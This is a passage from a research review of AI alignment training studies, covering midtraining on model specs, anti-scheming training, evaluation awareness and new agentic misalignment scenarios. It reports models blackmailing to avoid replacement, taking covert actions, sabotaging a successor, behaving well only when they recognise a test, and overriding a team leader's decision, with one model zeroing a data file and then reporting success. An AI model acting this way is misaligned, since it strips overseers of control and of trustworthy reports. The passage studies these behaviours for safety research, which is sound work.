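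Two months later, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, reported much better results from midtraining models on documents that discuss a model spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave. Their spec explained why a model shouldn't do harm to preserve itself or protect its goals. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that demonstrate the spec. In the test, each model managed a company's email, where it discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by causing harm.

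| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning, no midtraining | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The figures are rates of misaligned actions. Midtraining also cut the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But with enough data, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misalignment after fine-tuning with reasoning alone, so this test can't show any remaining advantage of midtraining.

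Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, retested the models that Li and colleagues had released. They confirmed a large benefit for Qwen2.5-32B, whose misalignment rate was 3.3% with midtraining and 47.9% without it. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 10.7% and 14.0%, a much smaller benefit than the original figures suggest.

### Why the midtraining results differ

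OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues included it, and found that midtraining and fine-tuning together worked far better than midtraining alone. In one experiment, they trained two copies of a small Llama model on different explanations for the same preferences about cheese, one based on affordability and the other on support for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in other areas, such as transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The main effect of documents may therefore be to change what a model infers from later examples.

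This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also got results by training on documents and then fine-tuning only on general chats. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a large collection of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though neither the constitution nor the stories targeted the blackmail scenario.

The tests also differ. Li and colleagues tested their models in an unfamiliar format but on a familiar subject, since both the spec and the email scenario deal with self-preservation. OpenAI's agent tests covered other kinds of misconduct, such as falsifying logs and cheating on programming tasks. The aligned documents did lead to better conduct than the misaligned ones in OpenAI's version of the blackmail scenario. The two studies therefore disagree less about this kind of scenario than their overall results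 suggest.

Later training may matter most. Baines and colleagues invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on examples in which both policies gave the same answer. When the policies conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. The two models endorsed the charter about equally when questioned in a chat, so a chat test would have missed the difference.

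The effect of the documents also depended on the kind of training that came after them. In another model, charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 points when the team then used ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning without reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning training may have similarly weakened the effect of its documents. Anthropic found that the benefits of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but it used tasks that rewarded harmless conduct, which would tend to reinforce those benefits.

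Baines and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes close to testing effective robustness. They fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven deciding rules. Models with and without charter documents followed these five almost perfectly. On the other two rules, the largest model scored 53% with the documents and 19% without them, and a smaller one scored 37% and 26%. Because the models scored equally on the first five rules, the gap on the other two suggests that the documents added effective robustness. However, the documents had described all seven rules, so the last two were new only relative to the fine-tuning data. The benefit shrank when the team removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents.

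Midtraining may still help good conduct survive later training. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained the released Qwen3-32B models further on harmless conversations, the midtrained model lost up to 39% of its improvement in the misalignment test, compared with up to 88% for the model without midtraining. They ran this experiment only once for each model.

### Anti-scheming training

Some misconduct is harder to test for because the model may try to hide it. One example is scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming. The study measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

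The team used deliberative alignment, the method described earlier for refusals, with a short set of rules against deception. The rules require the model to take no covert actions, to report violations, and to refuse a task and alert a human if it can't comply. The training scenarios covered only secret rule-breaking, a narrow kind of misconduct. Other researchers independently built 26 tests that also covered sabotage, reward hacking and deliberately poor performance.

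| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, 26 OOD tests | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, 26 OOD tests | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | not stated | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The chats resemble real conversations with ChatGPT, including cases where a model might falsely claim to have finished a task. Training cut deception in these chats by 55%, compared with a 97% cut in o3's covert actions. OpenAI cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable, but a gap this large could mean that the models behaved better mainly in situations that looked like tests.

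Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which summarizes the study by Schoen and colleagues, reports that additional capability training raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the 8.7% measured before anti-scheming training. In another test, the team gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor and then applied the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed this goal, but further probing found cases where the model acted on it.

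### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can look robust across many unrelated tests. Suppose it recognises a share a of the test cases and always behaves well in them, and misbehaves at a rate u in the rest. Its measured rate of misconduct is

measured rate = (1 − a) × u

If anti-scheming training had left o3 misbehaving in 13% of the cases it did not recognise as tests, it would have to recognise 97% of the relevant cases as tests to score 0.4%. It would still misbehave 13% of the time in real use, where nothing looked like a test.

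Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because tests of sabotage, deception and reward hacking may differ in topic and format but share signs of being artificial, such as a conveniently placed temptation. A model can use these signs as a shortcut that works on every test but fails in real use. Salaudeen and colleagues raised the same concern about image tests that never penalise shortcuts. Measuring effective robustness doesn't solve the problem either. If training makes a model better at recognising tests than ordinary models with the same ID score, its OOD scores rise above the baseline and ρ is positive.

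The researchers found direct evidence that recognising tests affects behaviour. Covert actions increased when they edited o3's written reasoning to remove thoughts about being tested, and decreased when they added such thoughts. Anti-scheming training also raised the share of samples in which the model mentioned being tested, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

These increases alone are too small to explain most of o3's improvement. Even if each additional mention had prevented one covert action, this would account for at most 2.2 points of o3's 12.6-point drop and 4.6 points of o4-mini's 8.4-point drop. Recognition could explain the rest only if the models often recognised tests without mentioning it.

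Recent work suggests that models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models did so with an AUC above 0.75 when asked directly. The paper treats spoken recognition as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the internal states of six open models separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. But these results don't establish that models use this ability to decide how to behave. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which mentioning a test had only a limited effect on behaviour.

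Ordinary training can also make models more likely to recognize that they are being tested. In an experimental OpenAI run that trained only capabilities, the share of samples that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. A newer model may therefore look better behaved than an older one without any change in its safety training. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that production reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards, which could produce good test scores for the wrong reason.

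Comparison with an equally trained model reduces this problem, because ordinary training affects both models. The trait experiment made this comparison, and some of its tests were built from real user conversations, which should contain fewer signs of a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these 16 tests, so its improvement isn't confined to artificial prompts. However, its average gain on these tests was 3.6 points, about a third of its gain on the others. Test recognition might explain part of the gap, but the two groups of tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

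### New scenarios for recent models

The older blackmail scenarios are now a weak test of new models, since developers have studied them closely and some models' training data may include descriptions of them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) therefore searched for new scenarios in which recent models misbehave. In one, a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment, but its team leader decides to go ahead. The agent has enough access to change the experiment without permission. The researchers ran each of 12 models 20 times.

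Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a key data file with zeros, then reported that the experiment had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's older misalignment scenarios, but in this one it interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs. It told the team each time. Opus 4.7 interfered in only 2 runs. A model that did well on the older scenarios could therefore still disregard a human decision in this one.

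These rates aren't estimates of how often the models would interfere in ordinary work. Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models may do better partly because nobody adapted it to them.

The runs also suggest that models don't always behave well when they recognise a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Recognising a test may even have encouraged some of the sabotage if the model treated the scenario as fiction. In that case, its test score would make it look worse than it is in real use.
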